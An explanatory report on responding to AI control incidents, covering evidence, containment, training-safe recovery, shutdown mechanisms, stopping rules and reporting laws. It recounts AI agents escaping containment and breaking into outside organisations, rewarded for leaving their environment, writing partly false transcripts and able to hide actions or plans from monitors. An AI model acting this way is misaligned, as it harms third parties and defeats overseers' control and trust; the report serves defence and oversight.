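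With the weights and the environment, investigators can replay the incident by putting the model back in the same situation. One replay proves little, because the model may act differently each time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop saw this as an obstacle to investigations. But a few hundred replays can show how often the model repeats the behavior, as in Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5 with three other models. Checkpoints help investigators find out when the behavior began. If the model stays within its limits with Monday's checkpoint but breaks them with Friday's, they can look at what training rewarded in between. The rejected calls show what else the agent attempted, which investigators could not work out from the damage alone.

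An agent may state its plan outright in its reasoning trace, the text it produces while working through a task. But the trace is weaker evidence than an independent log because it may not reflect what led to the action. METR also found that some of the OpenAI agents' transcripts were false in places. The agencies therefore want tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct each step.

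Old evidence is useful if an outsider turns out to have caused the incident. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) explains that poisoned training data may have entered a model weeks or months before anyone notices odd behavior, and that a compromised model leaves no clean log entry of the tampering. Responders may not know in the first few days whether they have an attack or a control incident, so they should keep enough evidence to investigate both.

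It is harder to decide how long to keep logs and other evidence. TechRadar notes that companies typically delete logs after 90 days, while Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Keeping logs longer costs money, and transcripts can contain personal data that privacy rules require the company to delete. An article in the National Law Review recommends resolving the conflict between retention and privacy rules before an incident. Preserved model weights also need protection from theft, especially if the incident revealed that the model can break into other people's systems.

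Investigators can't read 70,000 messages in a night, so they will use AI models to search and summarize them. The agencies ask that people verify the key facts and that models from outside the original model's family cross-check them. A related model may have learned similar behavior in training, and it might overlook or excuse what an unrelated one would flag. A developer that normally uses only its own models would have to run another developer's open-weight model on its own machines or send confidential transcripts to a competitor. Models from different companies also learn from overlapping data, so investigators still need to check the logs even when two models agree.

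The sixth practice is to shut down the activity. Software automatically stops the affected agents and pauses similar ones, while responders revoke credentials, rebuild compromised environments and remove anything the agents left behind. Responders need to look for other machines the agents have entered, as in an ordinary intrusion, and also for other agents that share the first one's weights, training, tools or task. Copies of a model can make the same mistake independently, so an agent on an unconnected machine may be just as likely to break its limits. After its July incident, OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down the last version from the same model family.

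Pausing too much is also a mistake. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organizations that can't establish the scope of an AI incident may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. If the model also supports a hospital's appointment system, shutting down too much could harm patients. The developer can avoid this only if it already has a record of where each version runs and what it can access.

### Recovering and reporting

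Under the seventh practice, the developer verifies and strengthens containment before agents resume work. It rebuilds from copies it knows to be sound, patches or reports the flaws the agent exploited, and checks that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. It can then replay the recorded incident to see whether the new controls would catch it. The controls must pass this test, but passing is fairly weak evidence that they will hold, because the next agent may take another route. People should therefore also try to get past the controls in new ways. AI systems can help, but the agencies would use them only where a mistake could not harm critical systems.

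The least familiar part is what the agencies call training-safe recovery. In reinforcement learning, software scores an agent's attempts at a task and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If an agent breaks its limits, finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't have looked and gets full marks, training on that attempt will make the next version of the model slightly more likely to do the same. The developer has to remove such attempts from the training data and, if the weights have already changed, may have to return to an earlier checkpoint.

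Punishing the behavior can teach the agent to hide it, a problem ordinary security teams don't face when they patch a server. If the developer lowers an agent's score whenever the monitor raises an alert, the agent can improve its score either by respecting its limits or by breaking them in ways the monitor misses. For example, it might stop writing down its plans. Alerts would become rarer in both cases, so the developer could not tell from them whether the model had improved or learned concealment. It would be safer to change the task so that breaking a limit no longer improves the agent's score, and to check the result with a monitor that was not used in training.

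The last three practices concern reporting. The eighth is to coordinate with affected parties, including those whose systems were only used to reach other systems, and to give their responders timelines and transcripts. This is needed because, according to TechRadar, the agencies tell a developer to revoke the credentials it controls, so the victims have to revoke the rest. The ninth is to notify the government. After making any legally required report, the developer can voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center what the agent did without authorization and why. A normal breach report might describe the damaged system in detail but include almost nothing about the model. The tenth is to inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, so that other developers can check for the same failure.

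The agencies also want an after-action report, along with a record of the decision to restart and the risk that leadership accepted. A useful report would include the timeline, the signals people missed, the reasons for each decision, and a list of corrections, each with an owner and a deadline. The National Law Review advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, so that the findings may stay privileged, meaning opponents in court cannot demand them. This protection gives a company a reason to keep its most candid account from other developers who could learn from it. The company could write a separate factual report to share, but would have to plan for that from the start.

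### From first alert to restart

Suppose a developer is in the second week of training 400 copies of a coding agent. The agents repair software in a closed environment that contains a canary password. At 2:10 on a Saturday morning, one agent uses the password. The table uses the severity levels above, and the "incident lead" is the person directing the response.

| Hours after alert | Decision | Owner | Evidence |
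|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Halt the agent and cut its network access | Automatic rule | Use of the canary password |
| 0:08 | Declare level 2; pause all 400 copies and cut their network access | On-call engineer | Gateway log showing that two more agents contacted the same unfamiliar server |
| 0:15 | Copy the paused machines, then shut them down | On-call security responder | Memory, disks, latest checkpoint and protected logs |
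| 0:50 | Raise to level 3; call the university that owns the server | Incident lead | Network log showing that agents wrote files there |
| 1:30 | Revoke exposed credentials; ask the university to revoke its own | Security responder and university | List of secrets the agents could read; the university's login records |
| 4:00 | Pause a second training run but let a third continue | Incident lead and research lead | The second run uses the same checkpoint and tools; the third uses an unrelated model with no network access |
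| 9:00 | Correct the number of agents involved from three to five | Two investigators | Transcripts searched by another company's model, then checked by hand against network logs |
| 12:00 | Notify the government, giving the cause as unknown | General counsel | Timeline and list of affected systems |
| 30:00 | Treat the model as well as the environment as faulty | Alignment lead | Replays in which the behavior is rare before Thursday's checkpoint and common after it |
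| 72:00 | Return to Wednesday's checkpoint and change the scoring | Training lead | Training records showing that agents gained points by leaving the environment |
| 110:00 | Approve the new controls | Head of security and outside auditor | A replay that sets off an alert within a minute; a successful shutdown test |
| 128:00 | Restart with 40 copies | Senior leadership | Written assessment of the remaining risk |

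The most important decision is the pause, which the engineer has to consider after eight minutes, when she knows very little. If the explanation turned out to be innocent, such as a colleague testing the canary, the developer would lose a few hours of training. But if she waited for proof that the other agents were involved, they could spend that time inside the university's network. The incident lead likewise calls the university without knowing why the agents went there or what they took, since the university can disconnect the server without that information.

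At 0:15, stopping the agents conflicts with preserving evidence. Copying the machines takes twelve minutes, and shutting them down erases what is in memory, including the agents' most recent work and any open connections. Most of the machines are already paused and offline, so waiting is fairly safe. But one is still sending data despite the block, so the responder cuts its power immediately, and investigators never learn what that agent was about to do. They can still see from the gateway log where the data went.

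Cutting network access should come first, because it destroys little evidence and stops most outside harm. A pause, a copy and a shutdown should follow, in that order. If any of the early steps fails while an agent can still affect others, the responder should skip to the shutdown. Security teams sometimes leave a human intruder connected to see what else the intruder has reached. This is much harder to justify when the developer's own agent is inside someone else's system, because the developer would be prolonging an intrusion it could end. Delay also gives the agents time to do more damage, as OpenAI found in July.

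A developer can reduce the conflict beforehand by continuously sending logs to a separate system. This is especially important if the developer follows the agencies' advice to use machines only once, because discarding a machine also discards any data not yet copied from it.

### Drills and events nobody planned for

One objection to detailed plans is that people write them around incidents they can already imagine. OpenAI's response on July 5, which dealt with the software service but not the agents, is an example. A more detailed plan might not have helped, and could even have made things worse by encouraging staff to follow the closest matching procedure. According to MeriTalk, NIST is only now considering a new part of its incident response guide for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions by AI.

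The objection applies much more to instructions that depend on the cause of an incident than to the rest of a plan. An engineer needs the authority to stop a run and the security lead's phone number, whatever the agents have done. Drills can show whether people cope when an incident doesn't match the plan. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants decide how to respond when a fictional AI system fails in a high-stakes setting. Google uses a drill called the Wheel of Misfortune, which can recreate real incidents from its production systems, according to O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*.

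A tabletop discussion can reveal that two managers each thought the other could authorize a shutdown, but the developer needs a live drill to test whether the shutdown works. In such a drill, the developer sets off a canary at night without warning the on-call staff and measures how long they take to halt a harmless test agent. The FedScoop article recommends that participants agree beforehand on what success means, record how long each decision takes, and assign someone to correct each failure. Without those records, participants can easily remember a drill as having gone well whether or not it did.

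Recreating past incidents mostly prepares staff for similar ones, while hazard analysis can identify other kinds of failure. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, starts with the losses an organization wants to prevent. Analysts map who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives, then ask how each control action could lead to a loss. An action can be dangerous if it doesn't happen, happens in the wrong circumstances, comes too early or too late, or ends too soon or lasts too long. Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each of these failures.

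The command to halt a run can fail in several ways. At OpenAI, nobody gave it on June 27, and it came too late on July 19. The pause in evaluations after July 5 ended too soon. A halt in the wrong circumstances might switch off the monitors while some agents were still active. Analysts could have listed all of these failures in advance without predicting how an agent would get out, and each suggests something to put in the plan, such as a time limit for responding to an alert. But STPA covers only what analysts put on the map. OpenAI's analysts would have needed to recognize that a service for distributing software could also carry messages between agents. STPA makes a plan less dependent on particular scenarios, but developers still need to stop a run when something inexplicable happens.

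### What developers have published

Developers have told the public little about their own plans. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organization that promotes safety practices for frontier AI, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, says Guidelight used only public material and six priority practices from its own standard for controlling AI. The criteria included monitoring of systems inside the company, suspension of work after a rise in flagged behavior, independent checks and publication of the results.

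Guidelight gave particular weight to a containment plan, which Inc. Russia describes as a prewritten protocol that takes effect when a developer detects a model trying to evade control. The plan specifies which access to revoke, who may keep working with the model and on what conditions, and when to shut the model down completely.

OpenAI received the highest score, 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. Guidelight credited OpenAI for pausing or stopping work several times after safety incidents and for describing what it did before restarting, but found no formal public plan for future incidents. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety researcher, linked the better rating to what OpenAI disclosed after the Hugging Face breach. The top score therefore partly reflects OpenAI's response to a serious failure, and a developer with a good plan but no public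 incident would have had less evidence to show.

The larger limitation is that the method scores only what outsiders can verify. It gives no credit for an unpublished plan, so a low score does not establish that a company is unprepared. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it has a process for restricting a model's permissions, pausing workloads, limiting deployment or taking a model offline, and that it has used this process. Google said that the assessment missed some of its safety measures but did not answer when asked whether it had an internal containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one and pointed to its existing system for assessing risk. In these responses, none of the three companies said who can stop a run at night.

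The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an earlier set of ratings with different results in *Risk Governance* (2025). Three of the rating criteria directly concern incident response.

| Criterion, July 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear owner for every key risk | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
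| Protocols for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Escalation procedures for incidents | 75% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 75% |

Anthropic tied for the best escalation score here but was among the worst in Guidelight's assessment a year later. Both results could be fair, because a company can have an escalation procedure, which specifies who must hear about an incident, without a containment plan, which specifies what happens to the model. The difference is a reason not to treat either rating as a general measure of preparedness.

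The Future of Life Institute's more recent review, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), is harsher. No company scored above C- for existential safety. Reviewers acknowledged Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments and Meta's provisions for loss of control, but judged the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". They also objected that "detection is not prevention". That is true of monitoring, and even an excellent response plan would have the same limit.

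Companies have some reason to stay vague. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer cited by Inc. Russia, argues that a developer could face claims of deceptive advertising if it breaks very specific public commitments. Publishing the full plan might also give an attacker useful details, such as which alerts lead to a shutdown. Neither concern requires complete secrecy. The October practices already call for independent auditors to assess a developer's controls, monitoring and detection. The same auditors could read the confidential plan, watch an unannounced drill, and publish how long the staff took to stop the agents.

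## How a model can be restricted, paused or shut down

An engineer with the authority to stop an agent also needs a mechanism that works, and stopping the agent has to leave people safer. Electric power holds an elevator's fail-safe brakes open, so a power cut closes them. This design suits an elevator because a stationary elevator is safe. It would not suit an airliner, which cannot stop safely in midair.

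Nobody outside the company depends on a model in training, so its safe state is to produce no output and have no network connection. Shutting down a released model can cause harm because other organizations may rely on it. If a hospital uses the model to sort urgent messages from patients, those messages will keep arriving unsorted after it stops answering. A bank that uses it to screen payments for fraud would have to choose between letting payments through unchecked and holding all of them.

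For these customers, the safe state is a working substitute for the model. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) propose that developers and customers agree in advance on a substitute, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and write it into their contracts. For some uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien et al. think it may be safer to limit the model's role from the start than to rely on a fallback. Staff who rarely do the work by hand also get slower at it, which can make them a weaker fallback over time.

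Short interruptions seem tolerable so far. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes a worldwide failure in July that left users without either service. According to the entry, the outage caused no injuries and did not disrupt critical infrastructure. A two-week withdrawal would be harder to tolerate.

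### Restricting a released model

A deployment correction is a change to a released model's availability or abilities. O'Brien, Ee and Williams, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorted these changes into five groups. A developer can combine changes from different groups.

| Correction | Examples | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block an account or a region; serve only an approved list | The developer knows who is causing the harm, or whom it can trust |
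| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | The harm grows with volume, as with mass disinformation |
| Limits on features | Filter outputs; stop customers from retraining the model; restrict how far it can act alone | One ability causes the harm |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications; cut off tools such as web browsing | The harm arises in a particular setting |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model; power off its servers; delete it; bar its return until an independent review | Nothing narrower works |

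The approved list helps most with the hospital's problem, because the developer can keep serving critical customers while it cuts off everyone else. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a developer raises its hourly limit on prompts, and unknown users then run swarms of agents that attack a small country's government and steal trade secrets. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services, and tells the rest how to switch to other systems.

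Some corrections have to be automatic, because a user could receive instructions for making a pathogen before anyone at the developer had reviewed them. O'Brien and colleagues would therefore let software block such output without waiting for human review. They would keep manual triggers for dangers that nobody foresaw when setting the automatic thresholds. They cite Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the production line call a halt.

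Developers have since made corrections more targeted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for Astra, a model that can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Software checks Astra's reasoning and actions during a task and stops activity that looks unauthorized. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if another company's software started the task, the task stops. OpenAI also planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small, approved group of testers at first. The company admits that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

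Most of the AI products that companies have fully withdrawn were new. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. Almost no one had built anything on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw a model once it is part of many other products.

### Stopping a model during training or testing

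For an unreleased model, the developer can halt one run, pause other agents that share its weights or tools, or suspend compute, which means stopping a whole cluster of machines from running models. This is difficult mostly for technical reasons. Thousands of researchers at a large developer write and change their own training jobs, so a stop command that relies on each job's code will eventually fail on one of them. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed in September, when a research model gained internet access.

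In November, OpenAI announced a system that stops research jobs at the inference engine, the software that runs the model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job gets an identification number from a central service called Control Room. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor or a researcher has ended the job, the engine rejects the request. Jobs that use agents also need an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to run.

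Stopping a model can take up to 35 seconds because engines store recent permissions to avoid requesting them every time. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that model output also stops if the service goes down. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this protection first covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI expected to extend it to other research within days.

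The 35 seconds start only once a person or an automated system decides to stop the job, and that decision can take far longer. Under rules that OpenAI published in August, its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Agents could therefore keep acting for about an hour even if everyone followed the rules. That is still much faster than on July 19, when responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert.

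CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room, and no figures on how often it has ended jobs or how many of those were false alarms. The article adds that the rest of a job can keep running after the model stops responding. If an agent has already started a program it wrote, that program may no longer need the model, and responders would still have to cut the network connection.

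Software of this kind also depends on the machines carrying out its commands. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in September 2025 that developers should not take this for granted. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that he called for kill switches in the computing clusters themselves, along with hardware that monitors for abnormal behavior.

### When stopping is worth the cost

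Every stop costs something, if only idle machines, so a developer needs a way to compare that cost with the harm it might prevent. A simple rule is to stop when

p × H × e > C

where p is the probability of serious harm if the model keeps running, H is the size of that harm, e is the share of it that stopping would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping.

In an invented case, agents in training may have entered another company's network. The developer estimates a 5 percent probability of serious harm, which would amount to $200 million. It thinks an immediate two-day stop would prevent 80 percent of the harm and cost $2.4 million. The expected harm prevented is 0.05 × $200 million × 0.8, or $8 million, which exceeds the cost, so the developer should stop. Stopping would be justified at any probability above 1.5 percent, so the engineer on call doesn't have to believe that the alarm is real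 before acting.

Delay lowers e. If the agents have taken most of what they can reach after six hours, stopping may prevent only 20 percent of the harm. The left side then falls to $2 million and the rule favors letting the run continue, although the danger to the other company is as great as before. If investigators have meanwhile confirmed the intrusion, p rises to 1 and the rule again favors stopping, but by then $160 million of the damage can no longer be prevented.

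The next table uses the same numbers to compare four policies, assuming that six hours of investigation would show whether the alarm was real. Expected cost is the average over many such alarms, including the harm.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Keep running whatever happens | $10.0 million |
| Keep running while investigating; stop if the alarm is real | $8.1 million |
| Stop for two days at once | $4.4 million |
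| Pause while investigating; extend to two days if the alarm is real | $2.4 million |

A short pause is clearly the better choice because six hours cost only $300,000. By this reasoning, OpenAI should pause while staff spend 30 minutes checking a serious alert, not after they finish. The best argument against this is the number of false alarms, since 40 half-hour pauses in a day would cost $1 million at the same hourly rate.

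Customers' dependence on a model raises C. Suppose a full shutdown of a model already on the market would cost hospitals, banks and other customers $30 million. With the other numbers unchanged, the shutdown would still prevent only $8 million of expected harm, so the developer should keep the model running in some form. But it might cut off the model's tools for everyone except approved customers, which would prevent 60 percent of the harm, or $6 million, at a cost of $4 million. If customers had fallbacks in place and tested, so that a full shutdown cost only $5 million, the shutdown would become the better choice, with a net gain of $3 million compared with $2 million for the restriction. A developer that never arranged fallbacks may therefore be unable to justify its most effective measure.

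The rule has two serious weaknesses. Because the developer pays much of C while others may suffer most of H, a company that does the calculation itself will tend to stop too late. Also, no one knows p precisely. For a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the $30 million shutdown would be worthwhile at a probability of about 1 in 27,000, which no one can reliably distinguish from one in a million. In such cases it is better to agree on a trigger in advance. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer would then move all but safety-critical customers back to an older model until it had fixed the problem.

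However, a company can abandon such a commitment. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled back that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues described the pressure behind such decisions in 2023, warning that a cautious company could fall behind competitors that do not stop.

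### How developers stopped work in 2026

Developers stopped some work in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a fairly small case, in which the company suspended its staff's access to a model built for very long tasks. The model had failed in ways that earlier tests missed. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the model kept looking for ways around restrictions where previous models had tended to give up. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, retrained the model, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

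The Hugging Face breach led to larger stoppages. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Besides the breach, it cited early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in OpenAI's own safety framework. Astra was not involved in the breach.

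| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face breach | Varied by job | A separate check of each job, with stronger isolation where needed |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The breach and the evidence about Astra | Two weeks | Hardened and tested research environments; wider monitoring |
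| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model's internet access on September 20 | 11 days, until October 1 | No internet access; repairs to newly found flaws; better monitoring and shutdown systems |

Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during the August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), although the agents had hacked four other services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI still wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that the expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

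The August measures held for about three weeks after the largest run resumed. On September 20, a research model got onto the internet through a configuration error. Detection had improved since July: OpenAI's monitor caught this incident, according to The Insider, whereas the company had taken nine days to recognize its part in the Hugging Face breach. But the isolation, which OpenAI had believed was good enough when it restarted, was still inadequate.

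In September, OpenAI responded by removing open internet access, which it had failed to control, from the training of its most advanced models. It now trains them on an indexed collection of stored web pages and simulated sites. This also has drawbacks. Steven Adler of Guidelight had told Fortune that cutting data centers off from the internet would practically mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. Training on stored pages is an attempt to get most of that benefit without moving anyone, but it is too early to say how well the resulting models will perform.

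Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the new environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents had no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, which does not rule out harder routes.

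OpenAI alone judged whether it had met these conditions. It published its account on October 23, more than three weeks after training had resumed, so outsiders could not have objected in time. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither organization had verified the patches.

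In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, presumably because it had discovered that its models had broken into three organizations during such evaluations. Anthropic also began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own offline training.

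### Where shutdown stops working

All of these measures depend on the developer controlling the machines that run the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can stop offering the download but cannot recall copies that others have already made. It cannot recall stolen copies either. O'Brien and colleagues consider the corrections they propose largely unenforceable for open models, and they warn that the plan needs to include business partners and cloud providers that hold legitimate copies.

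A leaked model can also force a company to shut down a model it still controls. In another of the paper's hypothetical cases, people use a leaked model to find ways past the filters on a different company's more capable model, which then gives out dangerous biological information. The second company would like to keep serving its approved customers, but it withdraws the model entirely because attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts.

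Vox points out that even legitimate copies of models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centers, so shutting down one site would not stop them. A developer with good records can still reach its own copies, but it can't do much about a copy it doesn't know exists, so OpenAI keeps checking for models running outside Control Room. Governments would have a similar problem. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, establishing who was responsible emerged as one of the main needs.

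Customers without a fallback may suffer most from a successful shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues warn that losing a model could lead to deaths in some industries. Many customers would probably switch to a competitor within hours. If the competitor's model has the same flaw, much of the risk would remain, and the shutdown would prevent less harm than the developer expected.

### Options against a rogue AI

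The extreme case is an AI that has spread across the world's computers and is resisting attempts to remove it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three responses that a government could in principle carry out alone and quickly. The government could detonate a nuclear weapon high above the ground to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the global internet, or release specialized AI tools against the rogue system.

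None of these measures is a dependable last resort. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) reports that the study found each one highly uncertain, very hard to carry out and likely to cause catastrophic damage itself. The AI tools might hunt the rogue system directly or multiply and compete with it for computing resources. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that a hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. People could then be left with two systems they can't control. In the stopping rule, C is enormous for these measures and e is a guess, so only near certainty of something worse could justify them.

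The same paper offers a more graduated approach that separates accidents from cases in which an AI actively works against human control. For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, it recommends circuit breakers that cut connections automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices collapse. Against an adversarial AI, it recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each staying in force until people have verified that the threat is gone.

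Both approaches have three levels. The lowest affects at most a single data center. The middle one restricts important infrastructure, for example by shutting down computing clusters or parts of a network. The highest shuts down critical infrastructure, such as power, on a wide scale. The lowest level would have been enough for the 2026 incidents. The paper argues that circuit breakers should disconnect by default if someone tampers with them. It generally advises against using them at the highest level, where a fail-safe mechanism has no safe state to fall back to and a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people.

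Responders may not know at first whether they are dealing with an accident or an adversary, so it would be sensible to disconnect systems quickly, as an accident requires, and reconnect them with the caution an adversary calls for. The paper warns that lifting containment before removing the threat exposes everyone to it again. It suggests bringing systems back in a restricted "safe mode" for checks. OpenAI could have used such a mode when it resumed evaluations on July 7.

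The framework is theoretical, and nobody has tried its upper levels. Its most practical advice is to prepare for the damage a shutdown would do. Officials are more likely to order a shutdown when it is needed if they know that people can get through a long network or power failure. The paper's priorities are food supplies, medicines and backup power, which would also help in an ordinary blackout.

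## Reporting incidents to governments

Once a developer has stopped its agents, it may have to tell a government what they did. Reporting laws written for frontier AI are new and covered few of the incidents of 2026. California officials concluded that their state's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI did report it to the European Union, whose law covers a broader but less clearly defined range of incidents.

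### The parts of a reporting duty

A legislature first has to decide who must report. The developer usually has the best evidence, but someone else may learn of an incident first, as Hugging Face did in July. California therefore accepts reports from members of the public as well as developers. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

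The trigger for reporting determines which events get reported. A trigger based on risk can include an AI agent that broke into a company's systems and left before doing damage, which a trigger based on harm would exclude. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents. It lists several uses for reports, such as preventing repeats, finding new risks and pricing insurance. Near misses can provide useful information for all of these.

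A reporting deadline needs a starting point as well as a length. If it runs from discovery, slow detection does not count against the developer. In late September, Anthropic noticed its false tip to the Philadelphia police, and it told them in early October, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline running from discovery, although the agent had sent the tip in July.

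Short deadlines also force companies to report incidents before they know the cause. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, therefore let companies submit an incomplete report first and a complete one later, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains.

The remaining choices are who receives the report, what stays secret and what happens next. An office without technical staff may not recognize that a report is serious. Publishing the details before a flaw is fixed could help an attacker exploit it, but if the office never shares them, other developers can't learn from them. A report may lead to an investigation and an order to fix the problem, or only to an acknowledgment.

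### Four sets of rules

The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act and two US rules for cybersecurity incidents. The EU column includes the Code of Practice, which is voluntary and describes how developers can meet the Act's duties. The two cybersecurity rules are the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) and a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disclosure rule.

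| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | US cyber-incident rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | CIRCIA: critical infrastructure operators. SEC: listed companies |
| Trigger | Death or injury from theft of or tampering with weights, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Close to California's since amendments in 2026 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | CIRCIA: a substantial cyber incident. SEC: a material one |
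| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | CIRCIA: 72 hours from reasonably believing that an incident occurred. SEC: 4 business days from finding it material |
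| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | CIRCIA: CISA. SEC: a public filing |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | CIRCIA: no set fine, but CISA can issue a subpoena. SEC: ordinary securities penalties |

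SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Congress made CIRCIA's reporting duty depend on a rule from CISA, and CISA missed the October 2025 deadline to issue it. The EU's reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2, 2026.

The cyber rules have the shortest deadlines for most events, but they are a poor fit for control incidents because they mostly require reports from the organization whose systems an intruder entered. If a developer's agent breaks into a hospital, the hospital may have to report while the developer, which knows what the agent was doing, does not. The SEC rule also applies only to listed companies. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, so it may soon be subject to the rule, but even then it would have to disclose only incidents that affect its own systems and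 matter to investors.

### Why California did not require a report

At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 is not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The more specific reasons are in the law's four-clause definition of a "critical safety incident".

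One clause in the California Legislature's *SB 53* covers the theft or modification of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized access to them, if this results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents took credentials, internal data and code from Hugging Face. Nobody is known to have stolen OpenAI's weights, and nobody was injured.

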